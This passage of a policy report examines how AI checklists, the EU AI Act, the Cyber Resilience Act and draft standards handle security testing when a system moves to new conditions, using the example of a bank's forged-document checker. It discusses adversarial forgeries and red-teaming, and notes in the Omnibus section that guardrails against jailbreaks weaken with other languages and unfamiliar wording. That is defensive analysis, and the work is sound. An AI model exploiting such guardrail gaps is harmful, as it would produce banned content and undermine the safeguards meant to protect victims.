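| Did you consider different vulnerabilities, such as polluted data, physical infrastructure and cyber-attacks? | The same question with examples specific to AI: tampering with training data, misleading the model, and working out its parameters |
| Did you take measures to keep the system intact and resilient? | The same question, extended to the system's whole life |
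| Did you verify behaviour in unexpected situations and environments? | None among the security questions |
| Did you consider whether the system has a second, harmful use? | A question under general safety about malicious use and misuse |

ALTAI also has new questions about whether the system has a security certificate or meets a security standard, whether anyone has red-teamed it, and how long users will receive security updates. The red-teaming question is better than the lost question in one respect, because it is about something a team either did or did not do. But the bank could answer yes based on a red-team exercise done at the branch.

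Parts of the old question remain under other headings. Developers have to say whether their data represent the environment where the system will run, whether its operation could invalidate the assumptions behind its training, and whether they have a way to decide when a changed system needs a new review. The introduction to these questions comes closest to the 2019 wording, but developers don't have to respond to it. It says that systems should remain robust despite "potential changes in their operating environment" or the presence of hostile people and machines.

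On the website for *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the group explains that feedback led to a shorter list, with fewer overlaps and fewer adjectives open to interpretation. "Unexpected" is one such adjective, so the group may have dropped the question for that reason, though the explanation does not specifically mention it.

The question still appears in data-protection guidance. The *Checklist* from PANELFIT, a European research project, adapts the 2019 list and turns each question into a statement with a box to tick. One statement is that "the controller" has verified how the system behaves in unexpected situations and environments. In data-protection law, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For the document checker, that would normally be the bank, even though a software firm built the model.

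This gives the task to the party that knows where the system will run, though the bank may lack the firm's training data. PANELFIT also has a box for a process to describe when the system fails in certain settings. If the bank filled this in properly, it would have a list of the conditions in which clerks should take over.

### AI Verify's fourteen security checks

Singapore's AI Verify is a much longer checklist. The current version, released in May 2025, has 106 checks under 11 principles, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page. Companies can use it to assess themselves, and outside auditors can use it to check a company's claims. Each check has an outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that would support it. The user selects "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and adds an explanation if necessary.

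*AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, the full text, has 14 outcomes under security. The company should:

- train its staff, assess security risks and consider security when choosing a model;
- protect its supply chain, its data and models, and the computers on which it develops and runs them;
- prepare for incidents, and test the system before release;
- monitor inputs and outputs, and manage the risks of updates;
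- let outsiders report vulnerabilities, and dispose of old data and models safely.

For the risk assessment, the framework refers users to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, among other guidance.

None of the 14 outcomes calls for attack tests in a new environment. The closest is 5.9, which states that a company should release a system only after "appropriate and effective security checks and evaluation". If the bank treats the phone app as a new release, it should test again, but 5.9 does not specify that the test must involve phones or forgers who have adapted to them. If the bank treats the app as a new way to reach a model it has already released, it may decide that the old test is enough.

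In the security part, "environment" means computers and networks. Outcome 5.7 covers the environment in which the system runs, and the evidence includes access controls, logs and firewalls. A company that took this item seriously would probably not have left a Ray cluster open to the internet. But even if the bank secured every server, it could still accept a forged card photographed in glare.

### Related checks under safety and robustness

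Several checks outside the security part do deal with changed conditions.

| Check in AI Verify | What the company should do | What a truthful "Yes" could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3.2, generative AI only | Reassess the risks of models that it fine-tunes or adapts to new domains, and make sure fine-tuning does not weaken safety and security controls | Everything about the document checker, which is a classifier |
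| 4.5.1 | Where feasible, use confidence scores and detect inputs unlike the training data | Forgeries that look familiar to the detector |
| 6.5.1 | Have a review process that highlights changes in code, input data and output data | New attackers, or the loss of a human reviewer |
| 6.7.1 | Keep checking that live operating conditions match those assumed in development | A rise in successful attacks while accuracy stays level |

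Check 4.3.2 is the only one of these that mentions both new domains and security controls, and a company with an ordinary classifier can skip it. This limit is odd because malware detectors become less secure as they age, even if nobody fine-tunes them. Even for a language model, the check might not prompt a new test when a company connects its customer service model to an email account, because the company has not fine-tuned the model and could reasonably say that the domain is still customer service.

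Check 6.7.1 comes closest to the idea of a designed environment. Under it, companies compare live conditions with the "thesis" behind the original system and evaluate performance in realistic settings. But the evidence consists of measures such as drift, accuracy, response times and error rates. In the tissue-image experiment by Alhamoud and colleagues, this evidence would have revealed the small loss of accuracy at the new hospital but not the much larger loss of resistance to attack.

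The robustness part also covers attacks. Under 6.6, companies should consider defences against known attacks during training, watch for suspicious queries and act against suspicious users. AI Verify therefore covers both new conditions and attacks, but it has no check on how well attacks work in new conditions. As in ALTAI, only an introduction mentions both together, and it describes robustness in almost the same words as ALTAI's.

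This separation can mislead an assessor, especially if different teams fill in different parts. Suppose the bank's security team has trained its staff, locked down its servers and tested the checker with forged cards in the branch. It answers "Yes" to all 14 security outcomes. The data team notices that phone photographs differ from scans, retrains the model until honest customers get the right verdict as often as before, and answers "Yes" to 6.7.1. Both teams have answered truthfully, and the form shows no gap. But nobody has tested phone photographs of forged cards, and the model might accept 10% of them instead of 2%.

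An assessor could close the gap by asking which security tests the company has repeated in the conditions that its monitoring shows to be new. The assessor should also ask what has changed around the model. Removing the clerk alters none of the code, inputs or outputs that 6.5.1 covers, so a review limited to those three would miss the change.

### The Spanish guides

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisor, published two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones and a set of checklists in December 2025. They came from a *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which companies prepare AI systems for the EU's AI Act with official help. AESIA notes that the guides are not binding, and it planned to revise them once the EU had amended the Act.

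AESIA's robustness guide (2025) comes closer to the 2019 question than ALTAI does. Under the guide, a high-risk system should "detect when its operation takes place outside the domain of entry and execution" that follows from its intended purpose, and should be able to stop in a controlled way if it can no longer work within safe limits. Providers should also include foreseeable misuse in their analysis.

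The definition's weakness is its reference to intended purpose. If the software firm advertises its document checker for phones without testing it on them, a detector built to this definition could fail to flag the phone pictures that make the checker easier to fool.

AESIA's *Cybersecurity guideline* (2025) is more specific about attacks. It lists a "mismatch" between the development, test and production environments as a vulnerability, and explains that a system trained in simulation can make mistakes in the real world. It recommends identical hardware or *containers*, which package software together with everything it needs to run. This prevents errors caused by, for example, a different version of a software library, but the bank cannot make its customers' phones identical or control how forgers work.

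The same guide recommends detecting and recording inputs outside the system's domain, and blocking or slowing down suspicious sources. In one example, members of the public enter their own data into a system that decides on state aid. The provider adds a detector for unusual entries, which AESIA considers suitable because the data are numbers and fixed categories. Phone photographs would be much harder to screen this way.

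In that example, a red team also runs automated attacks every time the developers change the model, which is better than testing only once before release. But when the bank moves its checker to phones, the model stays the same, so a rule tied to model changes would not trigger a new test.

Another example, from the robustness guide, shows why a robustness test may reveal little about security. The system looks for false reports, meaning reports of things that did not happen. Testers take equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words at random and check whether the verdicts change. This shows how the system copes with small accidental differences, but someone trying to pass off a false report would choose the words deliberately and might change far more than 5% of them. AESIA warns that the results of such local tests do not extend to other examples.

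### Evidence and pass marks

The questions for US defence projects on the Tradewind AI website list natural and hostile changes together. Teams have to say whether they have tested the system and its components against natural and hostile disturbances, deliberate attack, drift, poisoned data, human error, and unintended or malicious use. The questions also cover whether teams tested every part, from the sensors to the environment, and whether they tested the parts together. No question explicitly requires a test that combines several of these conditions, but a team that works through the list in one sitting is more likely to notice that it should combine some of them, such as an attack on a system whose data have drifted.

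*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, has a yes-or-no item on whether the organisation has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". As the item is worded, an organisation whose system failed the tests completely would still answer "yes".

| Checklist | What it asks about new conditions | Evidence | Pass threshold | Legal status |
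|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 pilot list | Did you verify behaviour in unexpected situations and environments? | Not specified | None | Voluntary; a completed list does not prove legal compliance |
| ALTAI | Do the data represent the environment of use? Can you tell when a changed system needs a new review? | Mostly not specified | None | Voluntary self-assessment, with no guarantee of trustworthiness |
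| PANELFIT | Has the controller verified behaviour in unexpected situations and environments? | A ticked box | None | Guidance |
| AI Verify | Do live conditions match those assumed in development? | Records of monitoring and periodic validation | None fixed; the company chooses its alert levels | Voluntary |
| Tradewind AI | Have you tested against attack, drift and malicious use? | Written answers, updated during the project | None | Risk-assessment tool for defence projects |
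| AESIA's guides | Can the system detect use outside its domain? Do the test and production environments match? | Indicators, logs, audits and technical documentation | The provider must set thresholds; no values given | Not binding |
| Fraunhofer FOKUS | Have you recorded tests under difficult conditions? | Test reports | None | Aid to compliance with the AI Act |

None of these checklists sets a maximum attack success rate. A common limit would be hard to justify, because a rate of 5% might be tolerable for a spam filter and far too high for a system that opens bank accounts. So each organisation has to set its own limit, and it should do so before the test, because an organisation that sees the result first will be tempted to choose a limit its system already meets.

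The Spanish checklists do use a scale, but for a different purpose. AESIA's *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) describes one spreadsheet for each of 12 requirements, with robustness and cybersecurity in separate files. For each recommended measure, the company rates how difficult it would be to apply and selects one of eight levels:

| Level | State of the measure |
|---|---|
| L1 | Neither documented nor implemented |
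| L2 | Documentation under way, not implemented |
| L3 | Documented, not implemented |
| L4 | Documented, implementation under way |
| L5 | Documented and implemented |
| L6 | Implemented, not documented |
| L7 | Implemented, documentation under way |
| L8 | Not necessary for this system |

The spreadsheet then uses these answers to draw up a work plan. This makes sense for a company tracking what it still has to do, but the levels don't show how well a measure works. A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar pictures and one that catches 5% can both be at L5. Companies can also add their own measures. During the sandbox, officials judged whether these were suitable, which gave some protection against easy alternatives.

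### A weak and a strong answer

Suppose the bank has built its phone app but not yet launched it, and an auditor puts the 2019 question to the bank. A weak answer might look like this:

> Yes, the checker performs reliably in a wide range of conditions. The supplier tested it thoroughly before release, and it classifies 98% of documents correctly. The bank monitors the checker's performance continuously, and all relevant staff have completed security training. Records are available on request.

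Every sentence in the answer could be true, but it doesn't specify an environment or an attacker, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone has tried a forged document on a phone. The 98% accuracy figure is for ordinary documents, nearly all of them genuine. If fewer than 2% were forged, a checker that accepted every document would score above 98%.

A strong answer is longer and, in this case, less flattering:

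> The answer is partly yes. The bank tested the move from branch scanners to the phone app, and the app did not pass. The test assumed a forger who has a good printer and can use the app but has no inside knowledge of the model. One team spent two weeks designing forgeries for the scanner and two weeks designing others for phones, then submitted 1,000 in each setting, covering the 40 document types that the branches accept. The model accepted 20 forgeries from the scanner and 100 from phones. Out of 200 phone forgeries in each condition, it accepted 6 in daylight, 8 in indoor light, 10 in dim light, 16 with blur and 60 with glare. The results for blur and glare exceeded the 5% limit that the bank had set for every condition before the test. Until the app passes a new test, it may only collect photographs, and a clerk must see the customer and the original document before the bank opens an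 account. The team did not test other document types, stored images in place of live photographs, or attackers who have a copy of the model. The bank could not compare the training data with customers' photographs because the supplier did not share the data. The head of fraud prevention is responsible for this answer. The bank will repeat the test before it changes the model, the app, the accepted documents, the number of attempts or the clerks' role. The test report and the list of forgeries are attached.

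The auditor can now challenge the bank on specifics. Ten successes out of 200 in dim light only just meet the limit of 5% per attempt, and the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The limit itself may be too high, because a forger would get through about 14% of the time if the app allows three independent attempts. The lack of a test with stored images is also a serious gap. The weak answer has the same problems and probably others, but the auditor would have to find them alone.

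### Do checklists reward paperwork?

The two answers also illustrate the main complaint against checklists. On a form with only "Yes", "No" and "N/A", the bank with the strong answer should select "No" and the bank with the weak answer selects "Yes", so anyone who compares the forms without reading the explanations will prefer the bank that knows less about its own system.

Assessment checklists can accept evidence that doesn't show how a system behaves under attack. AI Verify calls for internal documentation for all 14 of its security outcomes. For three of them, the suggested documents are test results or logs, which record how the system behaved. For most of the others, a policy, a risk assessment or a training record may be enough. Under robustness, outcome 6.4 covers whether attacks or changes in users' behaviour could invalidate the assumptions behind the training. The process is to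 document the system's intended uses, risks and limitations, and the evidence is a model card containing them, which a company could write without running any attacks.

Some measures create a record that people paid attention even when they paid little. AESIA suggests, as one option, a confirmation window each time users open the system, to show that they have read the security instructions. Most people will soon start closing it without reading them. Staff can also fill in a long form with little attention, and a team with 106 checks to complete has a good reason to keep each answer short.

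The best argument for a checklist is that it can bring out unwritten assumptions. Many companies apparently did not realise when they started using Ray that anyone who could reach a cluster could run programs on it. A team that had to explain how its cluster would behave on an open network would have had to find this out or admit that it did not know. The 2019 question, though loosely worded, could have prompted that discussion, while a question about staff training could not.

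The High-Level Expert Group on AI recommends that a mixed team fill in its list. The team can include developers, purchasing officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. In the bank, a clerk might mention that forged cards often feel too thin. The data scientists would have no reason to know this, because a scan does not show a card's thickness. But the bank will learn it only if the team discusses the questions together. If a compliance officer sends each question to a different department, the clerk may never hear about the move to phones, and so may not think to mention the thin cards.

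Documents can also protect a system by passing information from one party to another. AESIA recommends that the provider's manual list the system's vulnerabilities and explain which controls the deployer may have to apply. A bank with such a manual would know that the software firm was relying on the bank to limit attempts or block stored images. But the manual, like the warnings in Ray's documentation, helps only if someone acts on it.

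The Spanish scale deals with part of the complaint by distinguishing documentation from implementation. A company that has an excellent policy but has not put it into practice is at L3, and one that has a working defence but has not documented it is at L6. But companies still grade themselves. AESIA reports that its checklists worked in the sandbox, but the manual gives no figures on whether the participants' systems became harder to attack.

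The complaint is therefore strongest against forms that accept a bare "yes" and a policy document. The reply is convincing when respondents have to name an environment, an attacker, a result and a limit, because another person can then check the answer. An auditor who doubts the bank's "yes" can ask for a phone, a lamp and a forged card from the test, and repeat the test.

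## What laws, standards and security certificates require

The most detailed legally binding rules on changed conditions are in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act. Its main technical requirements apply only to *high-risk* systems and do not take effect until the end of 2027 at the earliest.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

Some systems are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use. The listed uses include hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

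In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Duties for the uses in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The lawmakers blame the delay on late technical standards and on member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

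The document checker is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, but it exempts those that only confirm people are who they claim to be. It covers credit scoring but exempts fraud detection, and its entry on border control excludes systems that verify travel documents. Checking a passport before opening a bank account doesn't clearly match anything on the list. The official reading could still change, because the Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The checker could also become part of a high-risk system, for example if the bank used its results in credit scoring.

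If a provider lawfully sold a type and model of system before the high-risk rules start to apply, it can keep selling that model without complying until the design changes significantly. Moving a system to a new environment doesn't obviously change its design, so a supplier that first sold a system in 2026 might argue in 2029 that the rules still don't apply, even if customers now use it in conditions that nobody has tested. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

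### Before the sale: risks, resilience and instructions

Suppose that the checker were high-risk. Under Article 9, the software firm would have to run a risk-management process for as long as the system is in use. It would:

1. identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the checker as intended;
2. estimate the risks from intended use and from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*;
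3. add any risks that come to light through monitoring after the sale;
4. take measures to reduce them.

The clerk photographing a passport because the scanner is broken would be an example of such misuse, and a firm that sells to banks could easily foresee it. The Act also covers misuse that results from interaction with other systems.

Article 9 also requires tests before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider sets in advance. This is stricter than most of the checklists, which accept a test without a pass mark. But the thresholds have to suit the intended purpose, and the article does not explicitly require tests under misuse. A firm that had considered phone photographs but never tested its system on them could argue that it had done enough.

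The article also limits the provider's duty to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving customers adequate technical information. The software firm cannot keep a clerk in the branch, but it can warn the bank that the checker needs one. The risks must also concern health, safety or fundamental rights. A forged passport may lead to identity theft, which affects the victim's rights, but the article may not cover a loss that falls only on the bank.

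Article 15 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers robustness and cybersecurity in separate paragraphs. The robustness paragraph requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its environment. The cybersecurity paragraph requires it to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must address data poisoning, inputs designed to fool the model and attacks on confidentiality.

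The text separates new conditions from attacks, the same weakness the checklists had, but two of its requirements connect them. Security measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances", and a system must perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a checker fails the consistency requirement if it accepts 2% of forgeries from scanners and 10% from phones, provided that phones are part of its intended purpose. However, the article sets no acceptable rate.

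Some of the Act's terms are also hard to apply. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to align the legal terms with those of machine-learning research. Researchers often use "robustness" for resistance to attack, which the Act treats as cybersecurity, so a robustness test in the Act's sense may involve no attacker. It is also uncertain whether every forger is an "unauthorised third party". Anyone may submit a photograph through the bank's app, and a forger with a false card uses it the same way honest customers do. The wording fits a hacker better, but a court would probably consider the forger's aim and count this as an attack.

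Article 13 then requires the provider to pass on what it has learned. The instructions have to state the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. For the checker, a useful entry might be:

> In a test with 1,000 forged documents scanned at branches, the model accepted 20. The test assumed that a clerk handled the original and that each forger had one attempt. Glare, blur, stored images and repeated attempts may raise the acceptance rate for forgeries. The supplier has not tested the model on photographs from customers' phones.

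An entry like this would give the bank most of what it needs to plan its own test. The Act does not prescribe a format, so a careless provider might write only "Cybersecurity: high", which would not give the bank enough information to do so.

### After the sale: use, change and monitoring

Under Article 26, the bank's main duty as deployer is to follow the instructions. It must also assign human oversight to competent people, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and make sure the input data it controls are relevant and representative for the intended purpose. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. The bank must also monitor the system, but it can meet this duty by complying with financial rules on internal governance.

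Article 26 doesn't explicitly require the deployer to test the system by attacking it in its new environment. The article works well if the instructions are complete and the deployer follows them. A deployer that departs from them breaks the rule, but the article doesn't specify how the deployer should find out what it has put at risk.

Article 25 covers some of these departures by turning the deployer into a provider. This happens if the deployer:

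- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
- makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system that leaves it high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The new provider takes on all the duties, including the risk analysis, security tests and instructions, and must repeat the formal compliance assessment. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out that assessment itself, so a bank in this position would largely be judging its own work, as it does with a checklist.

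The Omnibus now states explicitly that the original supplier must give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and how the system fails, and targeted technical access for testing. This would help with the lack of access that limits Smith and colleagues' testing method, but "targeted" access need not include all the training data. The duty also does not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, so a cautious supplier has good reason to include that term in its contracts.

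Suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. Companies that break either duty now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The duty to sign an agreement does not cover free, open-source tools other than general-purpose models, so it would not have helped most users of Ray.

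Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life, including data from deployers. This could reveal that a system is being used somewhere the provider never planned. If the provider suddenly receives reports of blurred passports from thousands of different devices, it has good evidence that a bank is using the system outside its branches. Whether the provider also learns about successful forgeries depends on what the bank measures and shares. The Omnibus replaced a compulsory template for the monitoring plan with guidance and a voluntary template, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply.

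### An earlier duty to anticipate circumvention

One new rule in the Omnibus covers AI systems in general and takes effect sooner, on 2 December 2026. It bans systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies to systems built for this purpose, and to other systems if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards in place.

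The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account, including ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification. The lawmakers list refusal training and guardrails among the possible measures. They consider safeguards adequate if these match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely in each specific case. This is close to a legal duty to test for jailbreaks, though only for two types of content. Guardrails can weaken considerably in other languages and with unfamiliar wording, so a provider that had tested only plain English requests would have trouble demonstrating that its safeguards were adequate.

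Providers also have to correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Lawmakers thus assume that some attacks will succeed, and they regulate how the provider responds. For systems that anyone can download, they want the corrections to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, since it may be unable to update copies it no longer controls.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network, whether or not they contain AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the first high-risk rules in the AI Act.

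The manufacturer must base its cybersecurity risk assessment on the product's intended purpose, its reasonably foreseeable use and its conditions of use, such as the operational environment and the assets that need protection. It must update the assessment during the product's support period. It must also tell users about the security environment it has provided for and about foreseeable circumstances that could create significant risks.

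This describes the problem better than the AI Act does, because it makes the environment part of the security assessment. *Foreseeable use* is a broad term that includes use the manufacturer did not specify but that is likely to result from human behaviour or technical operations. A manufacturer of software without a password could hardly claim that an internet connection was unforeseeable. The law does not specify how much the assessment must rely on actual attacks, and a manufacturer may rely partly on analysis.

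A software firm that installs its checker on the bank's servers is probably selling such a product. If it offers the checker only as an online service, the service may fall outside the Act. The bank may also be the manufacturer of its own app, because a company that develops an app and offers it to the public under its own name can be a manufacturer even if the app is free. The bank may then have to carry out a risk assessment that covers customers' phones. The assessment would also have to cover server software that the app needs, if the bank developed it or had it developed. The bank would have to exercise due diligence on components from other companies.

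A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus repeats it in the AI Act to make it easier to find. It applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the protection Article 15 requires. A declaration that covered passwords, encryption and updates but left out forged documents designed to fool the model would not be enough. The rule does not cover accuracy or robustness.

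### The draft European standards

The laws leave most technical detail to standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. The Commission can then publish a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows such a *harmonised* standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, though companies may comply in other ways. An annex shows which clauses of the standard cover which requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

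No such standard is ready for robustness or cybersecurity. The robustness standard's old number, prEN 18229-2, may now lead to a different document. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, lists Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness, and AESIA referred Spanish companies to Part 2 under that title. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists Part 2 as covering transparency. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, from Germany's standards body, accuracy has moved to Part 4 and robustness to Part 5. It lists Part 5 as a separate project that began on 4 August 2026, just under sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply.

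*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) criticised the planned standards for being too general. It argues that robustness depends on context, so an assessor has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system has to withstand, and where it operates. The use, the data and the model then determine suitable tests and metrics. The planned standards covered all sectors and did not yet offer this detail. The paper proposes adding layers of more specific standards beneath a general framework. For a document checker, a specific layer might require tests with glare, which would be irrelevant to a system that reads job applications.

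The cybersecurity standard is further along. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is a May 2026 draft with a warning not to refer to it as a European Standard. The public could comment until 15 July, and a standards catalogue listed 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. Under the draft, a provider would determine its system's relevant circumstances, identify weaknesses and threats, decide which risks matter, choose protective measures, test them and document the results.

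The draft distinguishes two ideas that the AI Act leaves vague. An *environment* is the sum of a system's long-term physical, digital and organisational factors that affect cybersecurity. *Circumstances* are short-term conditions within that environment that create or shape a risk. Moving from branch to phone changes the environment, while a lamp that causes glare is a circumstance. Because organisational factors count, the loss of the clerk also belongs in the assessment, even though it doesn't change the model or its data.

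The draft's clause on testing covers attackers' knowledge, red-teaming, acceptance criteria and the life-cycle events that trigger tests. The list of triggers will be especially important for systems that move to a new environment, because a rule that required tests only after model updates would not cover the bank's app.

The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security, such as the protection of servers and networks, to other standards. A provider could therefore follow it completely and still leave a server exposed to the internet. The draft also lets providers replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, if they justify this in their technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because the field changes so fast, but an outside assessor will need enough expertise to recognise a poor justification.

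To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that an AI standard can skip the usual formal vote if the public enquiry has a positive outcome. Comments from the enquiry then go into the next version. Companies would get a standard sooner, but the first version might contain faults that commenters had already pointed out.

EN 18286, a quality management standard, is closer to use. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* lists it as applying as a harmonised standard from 14 October 2026. The standard covers the provider's procedures, including monitoring after the sale, but not how well a given system resists attack.

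### Guidance from Britain and the Pentagon

The UK government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It has 13 principles and divides the work between developers and system operators, roughly the AI Act's providers and deployers. The European standards body ETSI turned it into a technical specification that year and then into a European standard, EN 304 223, which groups the principles into five phases from design to end of life. The standard is voluntary and isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it brings no presumption of compliance with the Act.

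The UK code addresses changes after the sale more directly than the AI Act. Under the code, developers and operators should repeat their threat modelling when they introduce or update a setting or configuration option. Operators should test a system before deploying it, with the developer's support, and watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security. A bank that followed the code would probably have treated the app as a new deployment and tested the checker on phones before launch. However, it could still define "deployment" narrowly, as the day it first installed the model.

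The US Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) helps the department's staff adapt their existing security process to AI instead of setting up a separate one. The guide is advisory, but the process is mandatory for the department's systems. An official has to accept the risk of running a system before it goes into use, and a significant change can require a new decision. This makes a named person responsible for the system in its actual setting more clearly than the UK code or the AI Act does. The process doesn't bind companies outside the department's projects and contracts.

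| Instrument | Legal force in October 2026 | Who it addresses | What it requires when conditions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Analysis of foreseeable misuse; new assessment after a substantial modification |
| AI Act, ban on abusive images | Binding from December 2026 | Providers and deployers | Safeguards that allow for foreseeable misuse |
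| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties binding now, the rest from December 2027 | Manufacturers of connected products | Risk assessment that covers the operational environment |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Nobody yet | Analysis of environment and circumstances; tests at set points in the life cycle |
| Robustness standard, Part 5 | Early project | Nobody yet | Not settled |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers and operators who adopt them | New threat model when settings change; tests before deployment |
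| US defence guide | Advice on a process that is mandatory inside the department | Staff responsible for defence systems | New decision after a significant change |

### Certificates that depend on assumptions

Common Criteria offers an older solution. Its evaluators accept a product's stated assumptions about its environment as true. The product's security specification also sets objectives for the environment to meet, and its manual has to explain how users can meet them. Since 2025, the EU has run a certification scheme based on Common Criteria, called EUCC, which is voluntary unless a buyer or another law requires certification.

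A specification for the document checker might contain these assumptions:

- a trained clerk handles the original document;
- every image comes from a scanner that the bank maintains;
- the checker runs on a closed network;
- each customer has one attempt per visit;
- forgers have no copy of the model.

The app breaks at least the first four. A certificate for the branch would therefore not support any claim about the app, and the bank could work this out without testing. The strength of this approach is that it gives a clear answer and lets evaluators examine the product thoroughly, since they do not have to imagine every place where someone might install it.

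Its weakness is that the clear answer is only "unknown", so the certificate doesn't show whether the app accepts 3% of forgeries or 30%. It also doesn't stop a bank from using the app without reading the assumptions, and a supplier can make its product easier to certify by assuming the hardest attacks won't happen. Evaluators can object to unrealistic assumptions, but they may not know how customers will use the product in three years. Ray had no certificate, but its makers similarly assumed that users would run it on trusted networks, and many didn't.

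A duty to test beyond the assumptions would deal with part of this. If the firm also had to submit forged cards by phone, it would discover the rise to 10% before any customer did. But it is hard to decide where such a duty should end. Five assumptions give 31 combinations in which at least one is broken, and each assumption can be broken in many ways. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act use foreseeability as the limit, which is reasonable but vague. A supplier might not have foreseen in 2015 that customers would open accounts by phone, but the same claim would be hard to believe in 2026.

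The two approaches work better together. The supplier would state its assumptions, as in Common Criteria, and then test the ones that customers are most likely to break. For the checker, these are probably the assumptions about the scanner and the number of attempts. The supplier could leave the rest untested, as long as it said so clearly in the instructions. Articles 9 and 13 of the AI Act come close to this arrangement but don't clearly require the test.

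### Who has to reassess the checker after the move

Suppose the firm's instructions limit the checker to branch scanners, and the bank puts the model into its app without asking the firm. The checker is probably not high-risk, in which case the AI Act's technical duties do not apply to either company. The bank still has duties under other laws.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires most of them to assess the risks after each major change to their computer systems or to the processes that depend on them. Replacing the clerk with an app would likely count as one. Under the European Banking Authority's more specific guidelines on remote customer onboarding, a bank should test for fraud risks, including impersonation, and test the whole process from end to end before it introduces such a system. Because the app handles passport data,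 data-protection law also requires regular testing of security measures. These rules all place the main responsibility on the bank, which is the only party that knows about the clerk's removal, the number of attempts and the new network.

The software firm's responsibility then depends mostly on its contract and, from December 2027, on the Cyber Resilience Act if the checker is a product under that law. The firm would have to reassess the checker if phone use was foreseeable, even though the instructions exclude such use.

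If the checker were high-risk, the answer would depend on the instructions and on how a court classified the move:

| Situation | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions cover phones | Has to have tested phone use and stated the result | Follows the instructions, monitors the system and reports problems |
| The instructions exclude phones, and the move is a substantial modification | Has to hand over documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing | Becomes the provider and repeats the risk analysis, security tests and formal assessment |
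| The instructions exclude phones, but the move is not a substantial modification | Remains the provider, and has to have considered phone use if it was foreseeable | Breaks its duty to follow the instructions, with no explicit duty to run new attack tests |

The last two rows describe the same act by the same bank, and the law does not make clear which applies. One could argue that the bank has made a substantial modification, because the intended purpose includes the "specific context and conditions of use", which the bank has changed completely. But the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to the system, and the model is exactly as the firm delivered it. The answer depends largely on what counts as part of the system. Under prEN 18282, a system includes data processing and interfaces as well as a model, so replacing a scanner and a clerk's terminal with a public app would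 change the system. The bank could still argue that the purpose remains the detection of forged documents.

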